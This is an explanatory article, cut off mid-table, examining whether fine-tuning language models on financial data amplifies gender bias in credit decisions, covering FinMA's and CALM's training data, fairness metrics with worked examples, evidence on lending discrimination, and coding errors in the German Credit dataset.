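# Does fine-tuning language models on financial data amplify gender bias in credit decisions?

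## Financial language models, credit decisions and measures of gender disparity

Lenders have to judge whether a loan applicant will repay. Loan officers and statistical scoring models have long made that judgement. In the last few years, researchers have also tested large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on this task. Some of the models they used had been fine-tuned on financial data. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already been trained, called the base model, and changes its weights by training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The question here is whether fine-tuning on financial data widens the gap between men and women in a model's credit decisions.

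In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) ran ten openly available models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They concluded that language models fine-tuned on financial datasets "have the potential to amplify existing historical gender bias".

The claim that fine-tuning amplifies historical bias needs a point of comparison. A fine-tuned model may show a larger disparity than its training data or a larger one than its base model, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A model that only reproduces a disparity already present in its data or base model shows carry-over. The word "historical" also assumes that the model has absorbed some trace of past unequal treatment, which depends on its training data. Azime and colleagues did no fine-tuning of their own, and the only finance-tuned models among their ten were two variants of FinMA, which another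 team released in 2023. How to interpret the claim therefore depends largely on FinMA's training data.

### How developers adapt a language model to finance

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "the borrower missed three", it spreads probability over every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and puts most of it on something like "payments". Training adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, so that the token which really came next receives more probability. *FinRobot* (2024), a paper on a platform for financial applications of language models, sets out the quantity that this procedure minimises:

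L(θ) = − Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁ ; θ)

θ stands for the weights, wₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all the tokens in a training text. The sum would be zero if the model gave every actual token a probability of 1. The formula has no term for truth, creditworthiness or fairness. Any pattern that makes the text easier to predict, including patterns about men and women, can end up in the weights.

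Continued training on financial text uses this same kind of prediction, but on news, company filings or transcripts of investor calls. These documents have no questions or correct answers attached. The model gets better at the vocabulary of finance and may also pick up associations that the documents contain.

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of requests and answers. In *PIXIU*, the paper that introduced FinMA, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had domain experts write the instructions, then combined each one with an input text and the expected response. For one instruction, the model has to answer yes or no to whether a headline about gold mentions a price.

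Supervised tuning on credit records works by the same mechanism, but the input describes an applicant or borrower and the response is the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. If the label records whether the lender approved the loan, the model learns to imitate loan officers, including any prejudices they had. If it records whether the borrower repaid, the model learns only from the behaviour of people who received a loan.

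"Financial data" may mean news and filings, collections of task instructions, or loan records. Of these, only loan records routinely include both a person's gender and a credit outcome in the same training example. Training on news headlines about gold could still change how a model treats female applicants, but less directly.

*FinGPT* (2023), a paper on instruction tuning for finance, notes that a developer can leave a model's parameters intact and change the wording of the prompt instead. A zero-shot prompt asks for a decision without solved examples, and a few-shot prompt includes a few. Either may change the answers a great deal without changing the parameters, so a disparity that appears only when someone adds examples to the prompt is not evidence about fine-tuning.

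Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. Suppose one weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and trains two smaller matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The tuned model then uses W + BA in place of W. B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the number in W, but training them can still have a sizeable effect. Feng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few*, used LoRA to turn Llama2-chat, a general model from Meta, into a credit model called CALM. On a card-fraud dataset, the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the truth (0 when the answers are no better than chance, 1 when they are all right) rose from −0.02 to 0.19.

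### The training data of FinBERT, FinGPT, Fin-R1 and CALM

More than one model is called FinBERT. Araci (2019), in *FinBERT*, took BERT, a general model that is small by later standards, and trained it further to analyze sentiment in financial text. Xie and colleagues list its sources as TRC2-financial, a collection of Reuters news, and the Financial PhraseBank, which contains sentences from financial news that experts had marked as positive, negative or neutral. Yang, Uy and Huang (2020), also in a paper titled *FinBERT*, trained a different model on financial communications, 4.9 billion tokens by Xie and colleagues' count, and tested it on sentiment too. A sentiment classifier would need further tuning before it could make credit decisions.

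FinGPT is better described as a family of models. In *FinGPT*, Yang, Liu and Wang (2023) aimed to give the public open access to internet-scale financial data, and used LoRA to tune models at low cost. According to *FinRobot*, the FinGPT models are made mainly by supervised fine-tuning of open general models on financial instructions and responses. In *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter version built on Llama 2. They report that it was trained further on a financial corpus and then tuned for sentiment with LoRA.

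Fin-R1 belongs to a later generation of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) assembled 60,091 training samples in Chinese and English from ten sources. Nearly half (48.7 per cent) came from FinCorpus, a Chinese collection of financial knowledge and text, and another 18.8 per cent from a set of questions and answers on financial terms and expertise. The rest includes arithmetic on company reports, sentiment in financial news, compliance questions, a few trading scripts and 179 items from a university's entrance examinations. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning for each sample, and a second model filtered out the poor samples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the remaining samples, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to one question and training favours those that score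 above the rest of the group. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues do not describe any of their ten sources as loan records. In one of their demonstrations, Fin-R1 judges a heavily indebted firm to be at high risk of default, but the borrower is a company, so the example does not involve gender.

CALM is the exception, because Feng and colleagues made it for credit and risk assessment. They took 30,135 training records from six public datasets and oversampled the rarer outcomes in four of them, which brought the total to about 45,000. Only about 4 per cent of the original records came from loan applicants, 700 from the German credit data and 483 from the Australian credit data. The other datasets concern card fraud, company bankruptcy and travel insurance claims. Gender is identifiable only in the 700 German records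 and in 7,340 records from one of the fraud datasets, because the Australian data replace all feature names with symbols and Feng and colleagues dropped gender from the insurance data, where 71 per cent of the entries were missing. CALM therefore provides some evidence about fine-tuning on loan records, but little of its training data paired an applicant's gender with a credit label.

### Did FinMA train on credit records?

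Whether FinMA was trained on credit data takes some checking, because its paper exists in two versions. The first (Xie and colleagues) lists 136,609 instruction samples from nine datasets, none of which concerns consumer credit. The conference version, *PIXIU* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2023), extends the list to fifteen datasets, including the German and Australian credit data, with 1,000 and 690 records. Its introduction also names credit scoring among the tasks for which the team collected training data. Taken alone, these details would suggest that FinMA had learned from loan records.

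The details, however, suggest that the credit data were not used for fine-tuning. According to a note to the list of evaluation data, the team used six of the datasets, including both credit sets, only for testing, and all 1,690 credit records appear in the test column. Xie and colleagues also report 128,640 samples of instruction data, which is the exact total of the nine datasets not reserved for testing.

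| Task in the conference version | Instruction samples | Part of the 128,640? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news and posts | 60,180 | yes |
| Headlines about gold | 11,412 | yes |
| Names in financial agreements | 6,090 | yes |
| Questions on earnings reports | 11,739 | yes |
| Stock price movements | 39,219 | yes |
| German and Australian credit records | 1,690 | no, test only |
| Four other test-only datasets | 4,071 | no, test only |

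FinMA's scores on the German and Australian credit records also suggest that it was not trained on them. The two variants that Azime and colleagues later used, one tuned on language tasks alone and the other on the full set, both had a Matthews correlation of 0.00 on each dataset. A model trained on those records would probably have done better. The training example closest to a loan is a 1999 loan agreement involving Silicon Valley Bank, where the task is to identify the names of organisations and places.

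So FinMA's fine-tuning data did not include past loan officers' decisions or past borrowers' repayments. If the model treats women differently from men, the difference must come from the general text behind its base model, the financial text and tasks, the way the question is posed in the test, or chance. "Historical gender bias" can then only mean bias in text. Azime and colleagues' sentence can be read that way, but a reader thinking of bank archives will probably take it as a stronger claim.

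Testing for amplification requires comparing FinMA with the correct base model. Hadj Kacem and colleagues describe FinMA as built on Llama 2, but Xie and colleagues, who developed it, report that they built both variants on the seven-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA.

### From a loan application to a yes or no

Credit data normally come as a table with one row for each applicant. A language model takes text, so someone must first turn each row into text, a step called serialization. Azime and colleagues compared several ways of serializing a row. For an invented applicant, a 41-year-old nurse who wants 6,000 euros over 24 months for a used car, three of them would give the following.

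| Format | The application as text |
|---|---|
| JSON | {age: 41, sex: female, job: nurse, amount: 6000, duration: 24 months, purpose: used car} |
| GReaT | age is 41, sex is female, job is nurse, amount is 6000, duration is 24 months, purpose is used car |
| LIFT | A 41-year-old female nurse wants to borrow 6,000 euros over 24 months for a used car. |

JSON is a common notation for data, and the other two names come from earlier research on tables and language models. Azime and colleagues also tried lists, short sentences, HTML and LaTeX, and found that the choice of format affected both accuracy and fairness. The facts are the same in every format, but the tokens differ, and so do the probabilities the model computes. Feng and colleagues described the features in words when their names were meaningful. When the data's owner had hidden the meanings, they gave only the values, labelled with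 codes such as A1 and A2.

If a lender deletes "sex: female" from the text but leaves the occupation "nurse", a model trained on text about many female nurses can still infer that the applicant is a woman. Occupation, part-time work and writing style can all be proxies for sex.

The serialized profile then goes into a prompt. Azime and colleagues cast the model as a financial expert, told it to judge how likely the person was to repay, and prescribed the permitted answers, for example "good" and "bad" for the German data. They wrote three wordings for each dataset and averaged the results. They did not wait for the model to write a reply. Their software compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the permitted answers and took the larger one:

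decision = the answer c in {good, bad} with the largest log P(c | prompt)

A counterfactual swap changes "female" to "male" in a credit application and nothing else. For example, a model might give "good" a probability of 0.42 and "bad" 0.37 for the female applicant, then 0.46 and 0.34 after the swap, with the remainder on other words. The application passes both times, so a study that counts only decisions would find no difference, even though the probabilities shifted with gender. For an applicant close to the approval threshold, the same shift could turn a refusal into an approval.

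Other researchers extract the model's answer differently. Feng and colleagues count the replies that match none of the permitted answers. On the Australian data, these made up 81 per cent of replies from ChatGLM2, a general model, so an approval rate computed from the remaining fifth would mean little. In their sentiment tests, Hadj Kacem and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the first token of the generative models' answers to tokens that could start a valid label.

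The wording of the question also matters. Hu and colleagues used the German data to ask whether a customer was likely to default, so "yes" counted against the applicant, whereas Azime and colleagues asked about repayment. In the Ghanaian part of their study, Azime and colleagues asked the model whether the person was likely to repay, but the label, by their own description of the data, records whether the applicant got the loan, so a model could answer the question correctly and still be marked wrong.

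Much less is known about how many lenders use language models in credit decisions than about how researchers test them. Azime and colleagues state that language models are "increasingly employed" in high-stakes tasks such as loan approval, but the works they cite for financial uses are research papers. Hadj Kacem and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the adoption of financial language models in real-world systems "remains limited", and named bias among the main obstacles. Neither paper gives figures on lenders. Feng and colleagues observed in 2023 that most companies still relied on specialised scoring systems. Xie and colleagues recommend FinMA for academic research only. Azime and colleagues advise practitioners to keep a well-tested tabular model as the baseline and to use a language model's output only as decision support until it beats that baseline in both accuracy and fairness. The evidence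 on gender and finance-tuned models therefore comes from experiments on public data, not from observations of loans that such models granted or refused.

### Four measures on one table of applicants

We can compare a model's decisions for men and women in several ways, which can give conflicting results. In an invented example with 200 applicants, we know who would repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
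| Applicants | 120 | 80 |
| Would repay | 90 | 60 |
| Would repay, and approved | 81 | 48 |
| Would default | 30 | 20 |
| Would default, and approved | 9 | 2 |
| All approved | 90 | 50 |

The statistical parity difference compares approval rates and ignores repayment altogether:

P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman) = 90/120 − 50/80 = 0.750 − 0.625 = **0.125**

The disparate impact ratio uses the same two rates but divides the women's by the men's, so that 1 means equal treatment:

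P(approved | woman) / P(approved | man) = 0.625 / 0.750 = **0.83**

The equal opportunity difference looks only at the people who would repay. The share of them that the model approves is its true positive rate:

P(approved | man who would repay) − P(approved | woman who would repay) = 81/90 − 48/60 = 0.90 − 0.80 = **0.10**

The average odds difference brings in the people who would default. The share of them that the model approves is its false positive rate, here 9/30 = 0.30 for men and 2/20 = 0.10 for women. The measure is the mean of the two gaps:

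½ × [(0.90 − 0.80) + (0.30 − 0.10)] = ½ × (0.10 + 0.20) = **0.15**

In this table, women do worse on every measure. Creditworthy women are refused twice as often as creditworthy men (20 per cent against 10), and men who will default are approved three times as often as women who will. Feng and colleagues advise caution when the equal opportunity or average odds difference exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, or when the disparate impact ratio, which they apply to the data, differs from 1 by more than 0.1. The ratio and the average odds difference fall outside these limits here, but the equal opportunity difference, at exactly 0.10, does not.

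The measures disagree further when men and women repay at different rates. For example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve everyone who will repay and nobody else. If 90 of the 120 men and 48 of the 80 women will repay, the approval rates are 0.75 and 0.60. The statistical parity difference is then 0.15 and the ratio 0.80, while the equal opportunity and average odds differences are both zero. No formula can settle whether this lender treats women unfairly, because that depends on why a smaller share of the women would repay and on whether one thinks a lender should be held responsible for the difference.

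The average odds difference can also hide a disparity when the gaps in true and false positive rates cancel out. If the model in the first table approved 8 of the 20 women who would default instead of 2, their false positive rate would be 0.40, against 0.30 for men. That gap of −0.10 would offset the 0.10 gap in true positive rates, making the average odds difference zero. Creditworthy women would still be refused twice as often as creditworthy men. The additional loans would go to women who would default, which would not help creditworthy women and arguably would not help the women who received the loans.

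A model that approves everyone scores zero on all three subtractive measures. So does a model that refuses everyone, although the ratio is then 0/0 and therefore undefined. Azime and colleagues included both artificial models as baselines. Zero disparity in a language model means little until one has checked that the model tells applicants apart.

Small samples are another problem. The equal opportunity difference of 0.10 would be zero if six more of the 60 creditworthy women had been approved, 54 instead of 48. If the applicants were a random sample from a larger population, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.06, and a 95 per cent interval would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.22. A gap of this size in a sample of 200 people therefore does not rule out equal treatment.

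Real data also don't show which applicants "would repay", because repayment is recorded only for people who got a loan. If the label is approval instead, the applicants who count as creditworthy are those a past lender approved, and the equal opportunity difference compares how often the model approves the men and the women in that group. If the lender rejected women who would have repaid, the measure leaves them out, so a model could copy the lender's prejudice exactly and still get a perfect score of zero.

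The sign of a difference depends on the order of subtraction. All the differences above subtract the women's rate from the men's, so a positive number means that women do worse. Azime and colleagues interpret their figures the same way, taking a negative equal opportunity difference to mean that the model disadvantages men. Feng and colleagues instead subtract the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's. Their equal opportunity difference of −0.121 for CALM and gender on the German data is therefore +0.121 when the women's rate is subtracted from the men's, which means that women are disadvantaged. Their disparate impact ratio needs no conversion, because they too put the women's rate in the numerator. The sign also reverses if the prompt asks about default and an analyst counts "yes" as the favourable answer, so a model that predicts default more often for women will appear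 to favour them. If a study reports only absolute values, they can show that a fine-tuned model treats men and women more unequally than its comparator does, but not which group is disadvantaged.

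## Gender disparity in past lending and in public credit datasets

Azime and colleagues refer to "existing historical gender bias", which presupposes that lenders have treated women worse than equally creditworthy men. In the United States, lenders once did so openly. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), credit managers relied on judgement or intuition, and often assumed that women managed money badly, were unlikely to earn their own income and would earn less once they had children. Lenders did not offer women credit independently, regardless of marital status or employment, and typically wanted a man to co-sign. Statistical scoring was introduced in the mid-twentieth century partly to curb these prejudices, but lenders kept using data tied to the same assumptions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited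 lenders from relying on sex or marital status.

Some studies of more recent lending find that women get worse terms or scores than their repayment justifies, while others find no gap. The results depend a good deal on which stage of lending a study examines.

### Loan officers' decisions

Women who own firms are often less likely than men to have a loan application approved, and those who do borrow tend to pay higher interest, put up more collateral and receive smaller loans. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) reviews studies that found such gaps after controlling for the firms' characteristics. These studies can't rule out that loan officers knew something relevant that the researchers did not.

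Experiments avoid this problem by changing the applicant's gender at random and holding the rest of the application constant. Arraiz and colleagues cite three such experiments. Montoya and colleagues (2020) found a gender gap in approval rates, Alibhai and colleagues (2019) found one in loan amounts in Turkey, and Brock and De Haas (2023), who tested bankers in a laboratory, found one in collateral requirements. A dataset that records only approval or refusal would miss the last two gaps.

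Arraiz and colleagues compare loan officers with an automatic rule at a large bank in Peru. In 2012 and 2013, the bank tested the personality, intelligence and integrity of small-business owners seeking working capital. It automatically offered a loan to anyone who scored above a cutoff, with the amount tied to the score. Anyone below the cutoff went to a loan officer, who visited the business and consulted an ordinary credit score. About half of the 1,883 applicants were women. People just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so a gender gap that appears only below it suggests that the loan officers are the cause.

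Loan officers made offers to similar shares of men and women, about 80 per cent. But within six months, 48 per cent of the men below the cutoff had taken out a new loan from some lender, and the rate for women was 18 percentage points lower after controls for sales, credit score and other characteristics. Women who borrowed received loans 61 per cent smaller than men's. Above the cutoff, Arraiz and colleagues found no statistically significant gap in borrowing or loan size. On both sides of the cutoff, women were also less likely than men to be in default two years later, which counts against the idea that officers had correctly judged them to be riskier.

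This is fairly good but indirect evidence that discretion hurt women at this bank. Arraiz and colleagues inferred worse offers from the size of the loans people took, and they did not control for the amount each applicant wanted. The comparison of borrowing rates rests on 279 applicants. The bank's own records of loan size, which cover fewer people, showed a gap in the same direction, but it was not significant. There was also no gender gap in borrowing before the pilot. Arraiz and colleagues suspect that the bank's officers, who had little experience with small firms, were more biased than officers elsewhere, and two of the experiments they cite found more bias among less experienced officers.

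### Scores and prices that overstate women's risk

Discrimination can also enter through a credit score, before anyone looks at the application. *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) describes a study of subprime borrowers in which Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang found that women's scores were about 6 to 8 points lower than men's, after controlling for payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history and other risk variables. They also found that women defaulted as often as men with the same score, or less often. This is stronger evidence of bias than the score gap alone, which could reflect something relevant that the controls left out.

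A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same risk, regardless of group. Liu and Liang's results suggest that the scores were miscalibrated and overstated women's risk. For most types of loan, the scores also predicted default slightly better among men than among women. A gap of 6 to 8 points is small, but it could determine whether someone near a lender's cutoff is approved, and Liu argues that it can also lead to higher interest rates and lower credit limits. The study covers subprime borrowing, so the gap may differ for people with stronger credit.

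In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found a similar error at a large US online lending platform. The platform approves and prices personal loans automatically, using a model that doesn't include gender. The researchers examined 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and estimated each borrower's gender from the first name. The annual return was 9.1 per cent on loans to women and 8.3 per cent on loans to men. If the platform had priced every loan correctly for its risk, the returns should have been about equal. The higher return on women's loans suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed.

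Coots and colleagues checked several other possible explanations for the gap. Risk aversion would have produced a gap in the opposite direction, because a lender that dislikes risk demands a higher return from riskier borrowers, and the men were the riskier group. Men might also be better at shopping around for a cheap loan, but the gap remained when Coots and colleagues estimated the returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the first loan requested.

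The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or gender. It predicted default risk accurately for men but slightly overestimated it for women. When they added race and gender, the predictions matched the observed default rates in every group. Under this second model, women's approval rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points and men's would fall by 0.5. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. A test of overall accuracy alone would therefore have missed the error for women.

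The results for race were the opposite. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, less than loans to any other group, and the substitute model underestimated their risk. So a model that ignores both race and gender can err against one group that has faced discrimination and in favour of another. A history of discrimination is not enough to predict the direction of the error, which has to be measured.

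### Why women's lower default rate does not prove a double standard

FinDev Gateway's *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024) argues that because women who receive loans are on average less risky than men who do, lenders must be holding women to a higher standard. Coots and colleagues explain why this does not follow.

Suppose a lender can judge risk perfectly and approves everyone whose chance of default is below 10 per cent. Half of the approved women have a 2 per cent chance of default and half have a 4 per cent chance. Half of the approved men have a 4 per cent chance and half have an 8 per cent chance. Women will then default at an average rate of 3 per cent and men at 6 per cent, although the lender used the same cutoff for both. A double standard would affect applicants near the cutoff, but a default rate averages over everyone approved. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

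Comparing returns largely avoids the problem, because a lender can charge each borrower a price that fits the risk. But this comparison only tests prices. Coots and colleagues note that a lender could refuse some minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest, and still show equal returns.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple also reported a large gap between his terms and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days. The New York State Department of Financial Services then investigated, using data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants.

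It found no violation of fair lending law. Its regression analysis showed that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no policy of judging them by different standards. The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples, for example, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

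This is strong evidence that the bank did not treat a woman worse than a man with the same credit file, but much weaker evidence that the files were a fair guide to risk. Coots and colleagues point out that when a model does not use gender, an audit that adjusts for all the model's inputs will correctly find that gender has no additional effect, even if the model systematically overstates women's risk. If the scores behind Apple Card had the flaw that Liu and Liang describe, the bank would have carried it into its credit decisions by treating equal scores equally.

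The department also noted that income, assets and credit history are lawful grounds for a decision but reflect past discrimination, and that lenders test new models on old lending data that may contain what it calls "legacy bias". If only the husband signed a couple's mortgage, the wife has less of a credit record, however reliably they paid. Lee and Yang (2024) suggest that thin credit histories may partly explain why women, who deal less often with formal financial institutions, have less access to credit. Other data may help borrowers who have no credit history. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning*, a study of a Mexican lender, found that transactions through a delivery app could predict their creditworthiness.

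### What happens when ordinary machine learning ignores gender

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, tested whether hiding gender from a credit model protects women. They trained models on a large public dataset from a global online lender and simulated its decisions on non-mortgage loans. Kelley and colleagues compared three kinds of law:

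- the lender may collect gender and use it in the model
- the lender may collect gender but may not use it as a feature in the model
- the lender may not collect gender at all

Kelley and colleagues found that prohibiting the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profit. Machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical models such as logistic regression. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) concludes that lenders should responsibly collect data on gender and other protected attributes and that the law needs updating.

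Hiding gender from a credit model can hurt women. Suppose 100 of a lender's borrowers work part-time, 80 women and 20 men. Four of the women default (5 per cent) and five of the men (25 per cent). A model that can use gender will learn both rates. A model that can't will learn only the combined rate and assign every part-time worker a risk of 9 per cent, nearly double the true figure for the women. This can happen without any prejudice if a feature such as part-time work predicts default differently for men and women.

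Because Kelley and colleagues ran a simulation on one lender's data, the size of the effect may not carry over to other lenders, but its direction agrees with what Coots and colleagues found in real loans. An ordinary credit model that ignores gender is therefore not a neutral standard for research on language models. A fine-tuned model could show a smaller disparity than such a model and still overstate women's risk. It could also show a larger disparity in approval rates because it had corrected an error about men.

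### Approval labels and repayment labels

A model trained on approval labels can reproduce the lender's prejudices. Repayment labels leave out everyone the lender refused, which can skew both what the model learns and how it scores in testing. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans. In each group, 50 people have a long credit history, and 45 of them would repay. The other 50 have a short history, and 35 of them would repay. The lender approves every man but only the women with a long history.

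| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 80 |
| Received a loan | 100 | 50 |
| Repaid | 80 | 45 |
| Repayment rate in the records | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |

If men and women are equally creditworthy but a lender has turned away women with short credit histories, its records will make women look safer than men. A model that relied on gender alone would learn from these records to favour women. A model that used both gender and credit history would have no examples of women with short histories, so its predictions for them would depend on how it generalised from other people. A lender's past prejudice against women therefore does not necessarily produce a model with the same prejudice.

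The missing applicants also distort the test. Suppose one model copies the lender's rule and approves all the men but only the women with long histories. In the records, it approves all 80 men who repaid and all 45 women who repaid, so the equal opportunity difference is zero. Among all applicants, it is

80/80 − 45/80 = 0.44

because the model refuses 35 women who would have repaid. A second model approves everyone with a long history and nobody else, whatever their gender. Its true equal opportunity difference is 45/80 − 45/80 = 0. But the records contain no women with short histories, so there the difference is

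45/80 − 45/45 = −0.44

and the model appears to discriminate heavily against men. Anyone who tested both models on these records would choose the discriminatory one.

FinDev Gateway's inference would be right in this example, where women repay more often because they had to meet a stricter standard to get a loan, but it was wrong in the earlier one. Repayment records alone are not enough to tell which situation a real lender is in.

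Coots and colleagues faced the same limit because they had repayment histories only for funded loans. A second dataset of 125,345 applications included people whom the platform had refused, but nobody can observe how they would have repaid. The Peruvian pilot partly avoided this problem. About 15 per cent of the men just above the cutoff, and a slightly larger share of the women, had failed the traditional screening but received an automatic offer. Some of them could then build a repayment record that the traditional screening would have prevented. Arraiz and colleagues found no rise in default above the cutoff.

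The developers of the Peruvian test based it on comparisons between past borrowers who defaulted and those who repaid, and between owners of more and less profitable businesses. They did not train it to imitate loan officers, which may be one reason the gender gap disappeared above the cutoff. However, the test's first version drew on only 920 pilot tests in Africa, and those borrowers too had already obtained a loan.

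### Four public datasets

Experiments on language models and credit mostly use small public datasets. The four relevant here differ in size and in what the label means.

| Dataset | Records | Recorded as women | Outcome by recorded gender | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 310, from a faulty field | Bad credit: 35.2 per cent of "women", 27.7 per cent of "men" | Repayment |
| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 | 18,112 | Default: 20.8 per cent of women, 24.2 per cent of men | Repayment |
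| Ghana | About 1,450 | Fewer than half | No rates in Azime and colleagues' paper | Approval |
| "United States", from Kaggle | 614 | 112, with 13 unknown | Approved: 67 per cent of women, 69 per cent of men | Approval |

*An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) describes the Taiwan data as records of credit-card customers in October 2005. The label is whether the customer defaulted the following month. The Taiwan dataset is the largest of the four and has the most women, but it includes only people who already had a card. Because it has no data on people the banks refused, the lower default rate among women could reflect lower risk, stricter approval standards for women, or both.

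The Ghanaian data come from Sackey and Amponsah (2018), who studied gender discrimination in the country's commercial bank lending. The label records whether the bank granted the loan, so it could reflect prejudice that a model might copy. The data also include the ratio of the amount granted to the amount requested, which is known only after the bank has decided, so a model that is given this field already has much of the answer.

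Azime and colleagues' third dataset comes from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. They call it the United States dataset, but its origin is unclear. *Loan_data_set* (Umutoni, 2024), an uploaded copy with the same fields, describes the data only as "loan approval" and names no country, lender or year. Approval rates for men and women differ by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance with only 112 women in the dataset. A model trained on these decisions would have little gender disparity to amplify.

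Azime and colleagues' summary of the datasets also seems to swap two of the sizes. It lists 614 records for Ghana and 1,451 for the United States, but files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, that appear to belong to the same study have about 1,450 Ghanaian rows and 614 rows of loan-prediction data. Umutoni's copy of the loan-prediction data also has 614 rows. The swap does not change any measured disparity, but it matters for judging how much chance could have affected each result.

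Descriptions of the labels are also unreliable. Azime and colleagues describe the Kaggle label as the loan's status, such as whether the borrower paid it, whereas Umutoni's copy presents it as approval. Conversely, the German label records whether the borrower complied with the credit contract, but the page for Hugging Face's *German* presents it as whether the lender accepted the loan request. A developer who relied on that page would think a model was learning to imitate loan officers when it was learning to predict repayment.

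### The sex field in German Credit

German Credit is one of the most popular datasets in research on fair machine learning. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) cites a survey that ranked it third, with 35 uses, behind a dataset on criminal risk and one on income. Its records describe loans made between 1973 and 1975. The sample contains 700 good and 300 bad credits. Its compilers heavily oversampled the bad ones, so the overall default rate is a poor guide to lending even at the time.

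The sex field has a more serious problem. The original data have no separate field for sex, only one that combines sex with marital status. The code list that most researchers have used, which the University of Iowa reproduces, gives it these meanings:

| Code | Meaning in the original list |
|---|---|
| A91 | Male, divorced or separated |
| A92 | Female, divorced, separated or married |
| A93 | Male, single |
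| A94 | Male, married or widowed |
| A95 | Female, single |

Researchers usually merge the male codes into one group and the female codes into another. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) does this and reports 690 men, 191 of whom defaulted, and 310 women, 109 of whom defaulted.

In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the list of codes was wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the corrected version of the data, reports "severe errors in the coding information" of the earlier version. In the corrected list, the second code covers both non-single women and single men, so the sex of these applicants cannot be recovered. Single women have a code that the old list assigned to married or widowed men, so the "male" group also includes women. Widowed women have no clear place in the corrected list.

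The usual comparison of 310 women with 690 men therefore compares two mixed groups. The mixing depends on marital status, which is related to age. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 42.1 per cent of applicants aged 25 or under had bad credit, against 27.2 per cent of older applicants, and finds a direct link between age and the supposed sex field. Single men are probably younger than married men, so some of the higher default rate among the "women" may come from young single men.

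Correcting the code list does not restore the missing information, and reversing the sign of a result does not help. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) advises readers to treat experiments that extract sex from German Credit as "noisy at best". The old code list also reverses the field for foreign workers, so tests of nationality that rely on it swap the two groups. Public copies of the data add further errors. One on Hugging Face lists the first applicant, a 67-year-old with a loan of 1,169 marks, as female, while the original list identifies the same person as a single man.

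Researchers still make this error even though it has been corrected. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) divides the applicants into men and women using the old categories. The German files on Hugging Face that appear to come from Azime and colleagues' study also contain a gender field with only the values "male" and "female", which must be based on the same code. The problem affects Azime and colleagues' German results for FinMA and the equal opportunity difference of 0.121 that Feng and colleagues found for CALM, so neither can be read as a gap between actual men and women.

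A language model may react to the word "male" or "female" in a prompt whether or not it is true of the applicant. But a gap in the model's decisions between applicants labeled male and female mixes any such reaction with real differences in age, marital status and finances. A counterfactual swap, which changes only that word, isolates the reaction, so the applicant's true sex doesn't matter.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned CALM on 700 of these records, and some of the applicants labeled as women in them were single men. If CALM learned to associate being a woman with bad credit, it may have learned this partly from men's repayment records.

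## How fine-tuning could carry over, enlarge or reduce a disparity

A model fine-tuned on loan records can have the same gap between men's and women's approval rates as the records, or a wider or narrower one. The base model may already have had a gap before fine-tuning. Suppose three lenders each fine-tune a model on their past decisions. The table gives men's approval rate minus women's, in percentage points.

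| Lender | Training data | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Change from data | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 10 | +5 | −10 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 15 | −5 | +13 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 18 | +8 | +8 |

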